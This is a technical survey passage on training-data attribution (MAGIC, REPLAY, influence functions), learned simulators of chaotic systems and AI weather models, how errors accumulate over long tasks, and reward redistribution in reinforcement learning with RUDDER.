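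The classic formula also ignores the order of the data. As Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, point out, it gives two copies of an example the same score wherever they appeared in training. Yet language models often see each example only once, so its position matters. If θ moves halfway towards each of five numbers in turn, the last number counts for 1/2 of the result and the first for 1/32. For plain gradient descent, the effect of leaving out example z at step t is approximately

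ηₜ ∇L(test)ᵀ [ (I − η_T₋₁H_T₋₁) × … × (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) ] ∇L(z),

where ηₖ is the learning rate (the size of step k), Hₖ is the Hessian for that step's batch, and I is the identity matrix. Each factor in the square brackets is the Jacobian of one training step, so this is another long product of Jacobians.

They applied an approximate version to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. Examples from the very beginning and the later part of training had the most influence, with a long stretch of low influence in between. They attribute this pattern to early examples losing influence when later ones teach the same thing. Choosing the training data carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout, which supports the pattern. However, they checked individual influence scores against retraining only for a small network that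 recognizes handwritten digits.

### Differentiating through the whole run

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, compute the derivative exactly. A metagradient is the derivative of a finished model's output with respect to some choice made before training, such as the weights on the examples. If one training step is sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, w), the calculation works backwards through the run, like the adjoint method for the Lorenz equations:

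1. Compute Δ_T, the derivative of the output with respect to the final state.
2. At each earlier step t, multiply Δₜ₊₁ by ∂hₜ/∂w. This gives the effect that the example weights had through that step alone.
3. Multiply Δₜ₊₁ by ∂hₜ/∂sₜ to get Δₜ, and move back one step.
4. Add up the effects from all the steps.

The computer needs the states in reverse order, and storing all of them takes too much space. An algorithm called REPLAY stores a few and recreates the rest by rerunning parts of the training. For a run of 1,000 steps, it might save every hundredth state. To work through the last hundred steps, it reruns them and keeps every tenth state, then reruns the last ten steps and keeps every state. After differentiating through those ten steps, it deletes their states and recreates the states for the ten steps before them. It holds about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, but requires about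 three extra runs of training. The reruns must reproduce the original exactly, so the order of the data and all other random choices have to stay the same.

*GUILD* (2026) applies the method beyond classifiers and language models, using it to estimate how recorded demonstrations affect the performance of a robot that learns by imitation.

### Metasmooth training

An exact derivative can still be useless, as it was for the Lorenz equations. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training setups, the metagradients were often infinite. They call a setup metasmooth if its metagradient changes gradually with the choices made before training.

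To measure this, they train the network three times: on the original data, on data with a small random change, and on data with twice that change. If θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ are the resulting parameters, the score is

Ŝ = Σⱼ dⱼ sign(θ₁ⱼ − θ₀ⱼ) sign(θ₂ⱼ − θ₁ⱼ) / Σⱼ dⱼ, where dⱼ = |θ₂ⱼ − θ₀ⱼ|.

Each parameter counts as +1 if it moved in the same direction both times and −1 if it reversed, and parameters that moved further get more weight. A score near 1 indicates a smooth setup. The test doesn't use metagradients, so it is not affected by the numerical problems it is meant to detect.

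Engstrom and colleagues measured the metasmoothness of many versions of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Standard versions were not metasmooth. Widening the network, scaling down its final output and moving a normalisation step ahead of the nonlinear functions all improved metasmoothness. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

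Metagradients from smoother setups were also more useful. In one experiment, Engstrom and colleagues used them to corrupt a small fraction of the training images to lower the model's accuracy as much as possible. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%.

### Checking predictions by retraining

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses metagradients to compute influence functions exactly. Two runs on the same data usually produce different networks because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. No method can use the data to explain that difference, so Ilyas and Engstrom fix the randomness and ask only how one particular network would have turned out with different data.

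The test of MAGIC removes a random 1% of the training data, retrains with the same randomness, and records the loss on a test question. It repeats this for many random subsets and computes the rank correlation between the losses MAGIC predicted and the actual losses. A correlation of 1 means that MAGIC puts the subsets in the right order, and 0 is no better than guessing. The linear datamodeling score is this correlation averaged over test questions.

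Two other groups have since run the same kind of test. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2, a language model, 400 times. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) used 300 retrained models in each test. In the table, fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model.

| Training run | Tested by | MAGIC | Older methods |
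|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 1% removed | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 1% removed | Chen and colleagues | 0.91 | not tested |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Chen and colleagues | 0.78 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-2B on instructions, 1% removed | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.97 | about chance |
| Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | Quirke and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.18 to 0.39 |
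| Fine-tuning a GPT-2-style model on short stories, 1% removed | Chen and colleagues | 0.995 | not tested |

This is strong evidence for local analysis. Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 run has 600 steps, and a derivative taken at a single point predicts the effect of removing 500 of the 50,000 images from every step. The older methods also approximate a local derivative, so their low scores come more from poor approximation than from locality.

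Quirke and colleagues also tried MAGIC on a language model with 7 billion parameters, though they trained only a small set of added parameters. The run used 130 million tokens (words or parts of words) over about 1,000 steps. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC rated most helpful for a biosecurity test raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is a coarser check than a correlation over hundreds of retrainings, but it suggests the method still works on a larger model.

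### Longer runs and other random seeds

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure so far in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, then used MAGIC to find which data enabled the models to solve a kind of two-step problem absent from the training data.

On a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step as the calculation moved backwards. This compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵², while the largest value a 32-bit floating-point number can represent is about 3 × 10³⁸. Nearly 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Clipping the derivative made every score finite, but the correlation with retraining was only about 0.2, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Stronger damping in the optimizer prevented the model from learning arithmetic.

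Results were much better over short stretches of training. For a model with 152 million parameters, the typical correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 in each of four 100-step stretches. For a smaller model, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, but it was only 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400.

The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, since MAGIC did well on 600 steps of CIFAR-10 training, which was presumably smoother. Ilyas and Engstrom had found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand were enough to make a run smooth, though this meant ignoring the data in those steps. This remedy doesn't always work, since the 400-step stretch began after 2,755 steps and still failed.

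Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found similar limits in an approximate method that needs less compute, in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* The method's errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between an example and the end of training. When they fine-tuned the billion-parameter model Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation between the method's estimates and the results of retraining was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at a rate twelve times higher. Using a formula for an optimizer other than the one used in training roughly halved the correlation at the lowest rate.

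Even accurate scores may apply to only one training run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). Correlations were similarly low when the random seed changed. Knowing that a block helped one model therefore doesn't tell a developer whether it would help the next. To estimate that, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging scores over several seeds, which multiplies the computation required.

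Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples and retrained, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. But the worked examples were the only data in the format of the test, so the model may have learned the format from them as much as the arithmetic. *Under the Influence* (2026) raises this concern about influence functions in general, noting that an example may score highly because of another feature that happens to accompany the one of interest.

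### Many questions and large removals

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each answer to be explained, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, that is about 15 minutes on a single processor, which is faster than the older methods. For thousands of images, the older methods take less computation, because most of what they compute doesn't grow with the number of answers.

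Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by differentiating combinations of questions and estimating the individual scores from the results. Using 100 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 images, their best method reached a correlation of 0.45, about half of what MAGIC reached using 500 passes.

More computation of the same kind won't fix the straight-line assumption. Suppose two training examples contain the same fact, and either is enough for the model to learn it. Removing one changes nothing, so each has an influence of about zero, and the predicted effect of removing both is also about zero. But a model trained without both wouldn't learn the fact. Retraining with a random 1% of the data removed would rarely expose the error, because both examples would be removed only about once in 10,000 draws.

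The gap matters when someone wants to know what a model would be like if it had been trained without any of one artist's work, an example from *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026). Gunn's method adds higher-order derivatives, which capture how examples interact. He proves that the prediction error can be made as small as desired if those derivatives shrink quickly enough as the order increases. So far he has checked this condition only in minimal experiments with a very small language model.

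## Learned simulators that pass accuracy tests and fail over long runs

Data attribution is the study of how a model would change if its training changed. Most testing is simpler and checks whether the model's predictions are right. For a network that simulates a physical system, tests usually measure one-step accuracy, where every prediction starts from a correct state, but in use the network has to predict from its own earlier output.

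Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained networks to imitate the Lorenz equations at r = 28, where the system is chaotic. Each network takes a state (x, y, z) and returns the rate of change of each variable. A standard solver then computes a trajectory from these rates in steps of 0.01 time units. One network, trained on 10,000 points, had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points. But when run forward from a random starting state, it produced a trajectory unlike almost every trajectory of the true system.

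They then trained other networks to match the derivatives of the true system as well as its values. If F advances the true system by one step and F̂ is the network's version, this training minimises

‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖² + λ‖DF̂(x) − DF(x)‖²,

where DF and DF̂ are the Jacobians and λ sets how much they count. Both kinds of training gave similarly accurate rates of change, but the long runs were very different:

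| Network | Trained on | Distance from the true distribution of states | Error in the average state | Error in the Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward | values | 18.97 | 15.22 | 9.70 |
| Simple feedforward | values and derivatives | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| ResNet | values | 1.36 | 0.78 | 10.85 |
| ResNet | values and derivatives | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Fourier neural operator | values | 10.54 | 9.43 | 22.16 |
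| Fourier neural operator | values and derivatives | 1.31 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The third column gives the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the states of one run would have to move, on average, to match those of the other. A distance of 19 is very large, since x only ranges from about −20 to 20. The ResNet did much better than the other two networks when trained on values alone, so the choice of network matters too.

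### Why a small error can spoil a long run

No learned model can follow a chaotic system's exact trajectory for long, because any error grows. At best, the model's trajectory stays close to one that the true system could have taken. Shadowing theory, which underlies the derivative methods for the Lorenz equations, gives conditions for this, and Park and colleagues apply it to learned models.

The theory requires the model to match both the true step and its Jacobian, but training on values only ensures that it matches the step. Two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes, as in the earlier example of the rippled line r + 0.001 sin(10⁶r). A network with a small one-step error may therefore follow a trajectory that isn't close to any true one.

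If the derivatives match too, and the system is uniformly hyperbolic, a true trajectory stays close to the model's. But that true trajectory may be atypical, like the Lorenz run that never leaves its fixed point. Park and colleagues found a case of this in the "plucked tent map", a simple one-dimensional system. Their network matched the map's values and slopes well but got its long-run statistics wrong. They suspect this is more likely in systems whose statistics change sharply when the equations change slightly.

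The Lorenz equations are not quite uniformly hyperbolic, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but training on derivatives still helped. It also helped on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which had 127 variables in the version tested. The best network trained only on values got 2 of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents to within 10%, while the best one trained on derivatives as well got more than half. However, this training needs the true Jacobians, which take a lot of computation for large systems and are unavailable when the equations are unknown.

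### The invariant measure

A different check ignores the exact trajectory and asks how often the system visits each part of its range. For a chaotic system that settles into one pattern of behaviour, the answer is a probability distribution called the invariant measure. The probability of a region A is the share of time that a very long run spends there:

μ(A) = lim (1/T) × (time spent in A up to time T) as T goes to infinity.

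Almost every starting point gives the same answer. The measure is called "invariant" because many copies of the system that start out distributed this way are still distributed this way a step later.

Suppose a town's weather stays the same from one day to the next nine times out of ten, and wet and dry days are equally common. A forecaster who always predicts no change has a one-step accuracy of 90%. But if each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, a forecast that starts on a dry day stays dry forever, while the real town is dry half the time.

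Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors*, show why comparing long trajectories point by point is a poor alternative. They added noise to the starting states of a perfect simulator of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Its squared error rose quickly with the noise, while its long-run statistics changed much more gradually.

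A simulator can also match the distribution of states and still get the changes between them wrong. If half the runs of the no-change rule start wet and half start dry, the mix stays at 50:50, though no run ever changes. Park and colleagues found a subtler case, in which a generative model trained on Lorenz data reproduced the distribution of states well but got the rates of change wrong. It also needed about a million samples, compared with 10,000 for the networks trained on derivatives.

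### Training for the long run

Schiff, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *DySLIM*, add a penalty for the wrong distribution to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. In each round of training, the computer:

1. takes a batch of recorded states and runs the network forward from each of them for a few steps;
2. compares the resulting cloud of states with the original batch, and with where the real system had got to by then;
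3. adds the differences, suitably weighted, to the ordinary prediction loss.

The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy. If u and u′ are states drawn from one cloud, v and v′ are drawn from the other, and κ scores how close two states are, then

MMD² = E[κ(u, u′)] + E[κ(v, v′)] − 2E[κ(u, v)].

With a suitable κ, this is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The ordinary prediction loss is still needed, because a network that returned its input unchanged would preserve the distribution perfectly.

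Their hardest test was a two-dimensional turbulent flow with 4,096 variables. Adding the penalty to one-step training reduced the distance to the true distribution from 0.162 to 0.056. With curriculum training, which gradually lengthens the rollouts, the distance fell from 0.097 to 0.048. A third method trains the network to correct states it produced itself, and the penalty hardly changed the distance there (0.046 to 0.045). However, one measure of error in the flow's energy roughly doubled when the penalty was added to one-step training. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, one-step training was too unstable to use even with the penalty.

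Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, get information about derivatives without knowing the true Jacobians. For each recorded state, they find nearby states and measure how the group spreads out or contracts over the next few steps, then train the network to reproduce that motion. They leave out the closest neighbours to limit the effect of measurement noise. In tests on three chaotic systems with three to six variables, this gave more accurate Jacobians than DySLIM in every setting, while DySLIM was slightly better on long-run statistics. With only 1% noise, even ordinary training on ten-step rollouts learned the right distribution, so training on predictions alone can work, at least for small systems with clean data.

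A model's forecasts can improve while its long-run behaviour gets worse. In *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026) took networks that already reproduced the Lorenz system and fine-tuned them to assign a higher probability to short stretches of data. The networks' scores on unseen data improved, but their largest Lyapunov exponent, which had been about right, fell far below its true value, and their distribution of states became less accurate.

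*The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026), by Herz, Pals and colleagues, suggests a mechanism for this failure. A model forecasting a chaotic system several steps ahead should give a wide range of possible outcomes, but the usual score penalises wide ranges, so training can raise the score by making the learned system less chaotic. To prevent this, Herz and colleagues correct the model's state with a real observation after each prediction, before scoring the next one, and use the model's own Jacobians to calculate how uncertain each prediction should be.

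They tried both approaches on Lorenz-96, a chaotic system that Lorenz designed to resemble weather around a circle of latitude. Before fine-tuning, the error in the network's total expansion rate was 2.77. Scoring forecasts several steps ahead raised the error to 4.87 and left the network with dynamics that no longer expanded in any direction, while the corrected method lowered the error to 0.81. Longer forecasts during training therefore do not always help, and a well-designed score on single steps can do better. On a noisy version of the 1963 Lorenz equations, however, the original network was already good, and its dynamics were better left unchanged.

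### AI weather models

Weather forecasting is the most prominent use of learned simulators, and leading forecasting centres now run them. The models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. They typically predict the atmosphere's state 6 to 24 hours ahead and make longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in as input.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model, with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics. The two models' three-day wind forecasts were about equally accurate, with errors of 4.6 to 4.9 metres per second. Selz and Craig then ran each model five times from slightly different starting states and measured how far the forecasts spread apart. When the starting differences were as large as today's uncertainty about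 the state of the atmosphere, the two models gave broadly similar results.

When the initial differences were a thousand times smaller, disturbances in ICON still grew within hours in areas of storms and heavy rain, then spread to larger weather systems. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it limits forecasts to about two weeks however good the measurements are. In Pangu-Weather, the variance of the winds across the five forecasts only tripled in three days, leaving it about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. If the real atmosphere behaved like that, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Using Pangu-Weather to study a tiny early change would therefore greatly underestimate its effect.

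That study covered one AI model and one starting date. In a follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested six AI models from the same date. None of them reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. In some, errors grew rapidly at first, but this growth came from numerical noise and was unrelated to rainfall. It disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM when they ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. The estimated limit of predictability was 12 to 13 days with ICON and about 15 days with GraphCast, the AI model that came closest. Four newer models tested in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) spread errors correctly from small scales to large ones, but they too reproduced the rapid early growth of very small errors poorly.

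Selz and Craig blame the training data. The reconstructed weather differs from the real weather by far more than their tiny disturbances, so the data contain no examples of almost identical states drifting apart. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found the same failure in networks trained on simulated weather, which has no reconstruction errors. They trace it to the data being too coarse to include small, fast processes.

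They tested this on a version of Lorenz-96 with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. The networks given only the slow variables at long intervals forecast well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Those given all the data showed rapid error growth much like the real system's, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

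Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. It consists of four separate networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days and shows no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network's errors grow almost as fast as ICON's, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that loss may be accumulated error, since the 1-hour network runs on its own output 24 times as often. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not go as far as calling its error growth the real butterfly effect, partly because the network produces too much variation at the smallest scales.

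Surprisingly, the same kind of network can also be trained to work backwards. Given today's weather, it could usefully reconstruct past weather for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. Running the equations of physics backwards doesn't work in practice, because friction and mixing smooth out differences as time goes forward, and reversing them makes small errors grow rapidly. The network can work backwards because its coarse data leave out most of the processes that would cause this growth.

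Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect makes everyday forecasts worse, because uncertainty about the starting conditions is currently so large that other kinds of error growth dominate. They estimate this would change if that uncertainty fell to about a tenth of its current level. They trust the conventional models more for research on predictability.

### How errors accumulate

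Errors also build up in tasks that have nothing to do with chaos. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps fail independently, and one failure ruins the whole task, then the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The number of steps at which the success rate falls to s is

H = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
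| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

A test of single steps would barely distinguish 99% from 99.9%, but the second system can handle tasks ten times as long.

The formula is too pessimistic if the system can recover. Suppose a working system goes wrong at 1% of steps and, once wrong, has a 50% chance of recovering at each step. Its chance of being in error at any given step then levels off at about 2%.

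It can also be too optimistic, because one error may make others more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this for programs that learn by copying an expert, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). For example, a program might learn to drive from recordings of a good driver. If the driver never drifts towards the edge of the road, the recordings contain no examples of how to get back. After one small mistake, the program is in a situation it has never seen, and it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the drive.

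Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is still in familiar situations, and each bad step costs 1. A mistake at step t of a T-step task can then cost up to T − t + 1. Adding up these possible losses gives at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

The expected cost can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. With ε = 0.0001, it is at most about 0.5 for 100 steps and 2 for 200 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.02.

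This is a worst case. If the program can recover well enough that a mistake never adds more than u to the total cost, the expected cost is at most about uεT, which grows only in proportion to the length. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method for achieving this, called DAgger. The program drives, the expert says what it should have done in the situations it got into, and the program trains on those corrections too. The guarantee still depends on the situation being recoverable, because expert advice can't undo a crash.

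### Language models on long tasks

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) applied the same arithmetic to language models. They argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can complete. They measured this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt pairs words with numbers, and at each turn the model must look up the words it is given and add their numbers to a running total.

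Small models got nearly every answer right on the first turn, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so the assumption of independent errors did not hold. Long conversations may themselves lower accuracy, and a model's earlier mistakes may make later ones more likely.

To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at a fixed later turn. Since the conversations were equally long, any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors. Models made more mistakes when their history contained more mistakes, and making the models larger did not fix this. Length also had some effect, since accuracy fell even when the history had no errors.

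Models that reasoned step by step before answering could carry out far more steps in a single turn. They were also much less affected by errors in their history, which a test that starts every turn from a correct history would not have shown.

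## Dividing a delayed reward among the steps that earned it

Sinha and colleagues could check every turn of their task because each running total had a right answer, but many tasks give only one reward, at the end. Credit assignment means dividing responsibility for that outcome among the earlier decisions, and a reinforcement-learning agent can't learn without some way of doing it.

Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods, the two standard ways to divide a delayed reward, work poorly over long delays. Monte Carlo methods average the returns that followed an action. In the Key-to-Door task, those returns include noisy rewards from 90 steps of collecting apples, so an agent needs many episodes before the value of the key stands out. Temporal-difference methods update the estimated value of each step from the estimate for the next one, so information about the door's reward travels back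 to the key slowly. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, prove that the number of updates these methods need can grow exponentially with the delay.

One method trains a network to predict an episode's return from its sequence of states and actions. It then gives each step a reward equal to the change in the prediction at that step.

### Contribution and sensitivity

An older technique, "backpropagation through a model", also starts with a network that predicts the return. It differentiates the prediction with respect to each action and uses the derivatives to improve the policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues mention that the gradients can explode or vanish, but their main objection would apply even if they didn't. A derivative measures how a slight change to an action would change the prediction, which can be very different from what the action contributed.

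Suppose the network's prediction depends on the key as tanh(5k). Taking the key changes k from 0 to 1 and raises the prediction from 0 to 0.9999. But the curve is almost flat at k = 1, with a derivative of about 0.0009, so the key would look nearly irrelevant in a sensitivity analysis.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead propose "contribution analysis" and consider three forms of it. The first takes the differences between successive predictions. The second, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The third, layer-wise relevance propagation, distributes the prediction backward through the network's layers. They prefer the first because the other two use information from later in the episode and tend to produce noisier rewards. Integrated gradients would still get the tanh example right, since the average derivative between k =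 0 and k = 1 is exactly 0.9999. The objection therefore applies to a derivative taken at a single point, but not to derivatives averaged over the whole range.

### The change in the expected return

The rule follows from two requirements. Let q(sₜ, aₜ) be the action value, which is the expected return once the agent has taken action aₜ in state sₜ and follows its policy from then on. Suppose the only reward, R, comes at the end of the episode. We want to replace it with rewards h₀, h₁, …, h_T, one for each step, such that

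1. the new rewards add up to the same return, and
2. after any step, the rewards still to come add up to zero on average.

The second requirement removes the delay, so an agent can learn how good an action is by averaging the immediate rewards for it, without considering later rewards.

After step t, the expected return is q(sₜ, aₜ). Since future rewards add nothing on average, the rewards so far must already equal it:

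h₀ + h₁ + … + hₜ = q(sₜ, aₜ).

The same holds one step earlier, with t − 1 in place of t. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

hₜ = q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

and the first step gets h₀ = q(s₀, a₀). When we add up all the steps, every action value cancels except the last, q(s_T, a_T). If the final reward depends partly on chance, or the network has predicted it wrongly, a correction of R − q(s_T, a_T) at the end makes the total exactly R.

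Keeping the total matters because, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove, a redistribution that preserves the return of every episode doesn't change which policies are best. Bad predictions can slow learning down, but they don't change the goal. (This assumes that rewards count equally whenever they arrive.)

The change in expected return reflects both the agent's choices and luck. If the key breaks through no fault of the agent, the step at which it breaks gets a negative reward. The agent can still learn, because on average luck adds the same amount to every action available in a given state and so cancels out when the agent compares them. But someone explaining a single episode can't average out the luck.

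### What the key and the door each earn

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each step earns the change in the probability of success. For an agent that decides by coin flip, that probability is 1/4 at the start, 1/2 once it has the key and 1 once it opens the door. Getting the key earns 1/4 and opening the door earns 1/2. The remaining 1/4, which is the probability of success at the start, goes to the first step of the episode.

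The Shapley values from SHAP were 0.375 each for the key and the door. SHAP and RUDDER divide the same 0.75 and differ only in the order they use. Whichever event we learn about first adds 1/4, and the other adds 1/2. A Shapley value averages these amounts over both orders, while RUDDER uses only the order in which the events happened.

RUDDER's shares measure how much each step changed the expected reward at the time. This suits training, because an agent at the door can already observe whether it has the key. Shapley values measure how much each choice contributes when neither is treated as coming first. They may be more suitable if one person fetched the key, another opened the door, and the two have to split a prize.

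RUDDER's shares also depend on the policy, as these five episodes show:

| Agent and episode | First step | Key step | Door step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips; takes key, opens door | 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/2 | 1 |
| Coin flips; takes key, walks past | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Coin flips; leaves key, tries door | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes key half the time, then always opens door; takes key | 1/2 | +1/2 | 0 | 1 |
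| Always takes key and opens door | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, taking the key gets no share of the reward because the agent was certain to take it. Yet if we made the agent leave the key, the whole reward would disappear. A step with a share of zero did not change the forecast, but it may still have been essential. Finding out what would have happened otherwise requires an intervention.

### Explaining away

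A network given the whole episode may predict the return without using the decision that earned it. The state at the door includes has_key, so the network can use only has_key and the final action. The step at which the agent took the key may then get no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". A closely related problem arose in explaining why the agent opened the door, where the answer was also has_key and did not include step 5.

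To fix this, they give the network the difference between each state and the previous one. The flag has_key changes from 0 to 1 at step 5, so the input for that flag is 1 at that step and 0 at all the others. The input at the door doesn't show whether the agent has the key, so the network can predict the return only if it stored the change when it happened. Storing it changes the prediction at step 5, so that step gets the credit.

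This requires a network with memory, and RUDDER uses an LSTM. A feedforward network predicts separately from each state, with a different error each time, and the difference between two wrong predictions is indistinguishable from credit. An LSTM's successive predictions rely mostly on the same stored information, so their errors tend to cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

### Results in 2018

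Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on small artificial tasks. In one, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. Moving up and then right loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other first two moves earn 50 immediately and nothing later. In another, the agent has to approach a bomb to defuse it. It loses a little reward with every step towards the bomb, in return for an even chance of 1,000 points at the end. RUDDER learned these tasks faster than every method they compared it with, and its lead over temporal-difference methods appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

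The results on Atari games were more mixed. The researchers added RUDDER to PPO and trained agents on 52 games, with three random seeds each. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23. The clearest gains came in games with long delays. In Bowling, where points arrive only at the end of a turn, the score rose from 56 to 192, and in Seaquest it rose from 1,616 to 4,770. But the score fell from 102,916 to 23,367 in Gopher and from 32,383 to 15,068 in Hero, where the network had credited steps that earned nothing.

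Most of the failures that Arjona-Medina and colleagues examined came from the LSTM. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the problem was explaining away. Giving the network the difference between frames only partly remedied this on Atari, because the network also received the current frame. They also list very long sequences as a weakness of the LSTM. On Atari they trained it on chunks of 512 steps instead of whole games, to save computing time.

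### Do attributions over time find the right moments?

RUDDER's scores show whether an agent learned, but they are only indirect evidence of whether the credit went to the right steps. To check the credit directly, researchers need data in which they already know the right steps.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, made 70 artificial datasets in which each example has 50 features measured at 50 time steps. Most of the values are noise, but in a known block the researchers typically added a constant for one class and subtracted it for the other. They trained four kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, to tell the classes apart, then applied ten attribution methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and versions of SHAP.

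Although the classifiers were more than 95% accurate, most combinations of network and method failed to pick out the planted values. The methods were better at finding the right time steps than the right features within them, and they tended to mark nearly all the features of any step they marked as important. This matters less to someone who only wants to know when the decisive event occurred. But for LSTMs, hiding the values that a method rated most important lowered accuracy about as much as hiding values at random.

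The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. Ismail and colleagues got much better attribution maps by scoring time steps and features separately. They first hid each time step in turn and scored it by how much the whole map changed. For the steps that mattered most, they then hid each feature in turn to score it the same way, and multiplied the two scores.

Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, compared twelve methods on six datasets and found that none was best overall, so choosing a better method is not a general solution. In one test, they restored the top-rated values to a blank input until the classifier made 90% of its original predictions. On heartbeat recordings, this took 6% of the values with a method that blanks out one value at a time and 11% with integrated gradients. On hand gestures, integrated gradients did better, needing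 12% compared with 26% for the other method.

### Direct and mediated effects

In these benchmarks the planted values affect the answer directly. Over a long run, an early event often works through a later one, as the key does through has_key. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a paper from July 2026, tests what attribution methods do in this situation. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses two successive measurements, x₁ and x₂, and three simple models that forecast the next one:

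- Model A is βx₂. The second measurement follows from the first, x₂ = δx₁ + noise, so x₁ affects the forecast only through x₂.
- Model B is βx₂ + γx₁, on the same data. Here x₁ also has a direct effect.
- Model C is βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁), on data where x₂ is exactly δx₁. The extra term is always zero, so on real data the model behaves just like model A.

The paper's standard is that x₁ should get a score of zero in models A and C, and a positive score in model B.

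| Method | Model A (should be 0) | Model B (should be positive) | Model C (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
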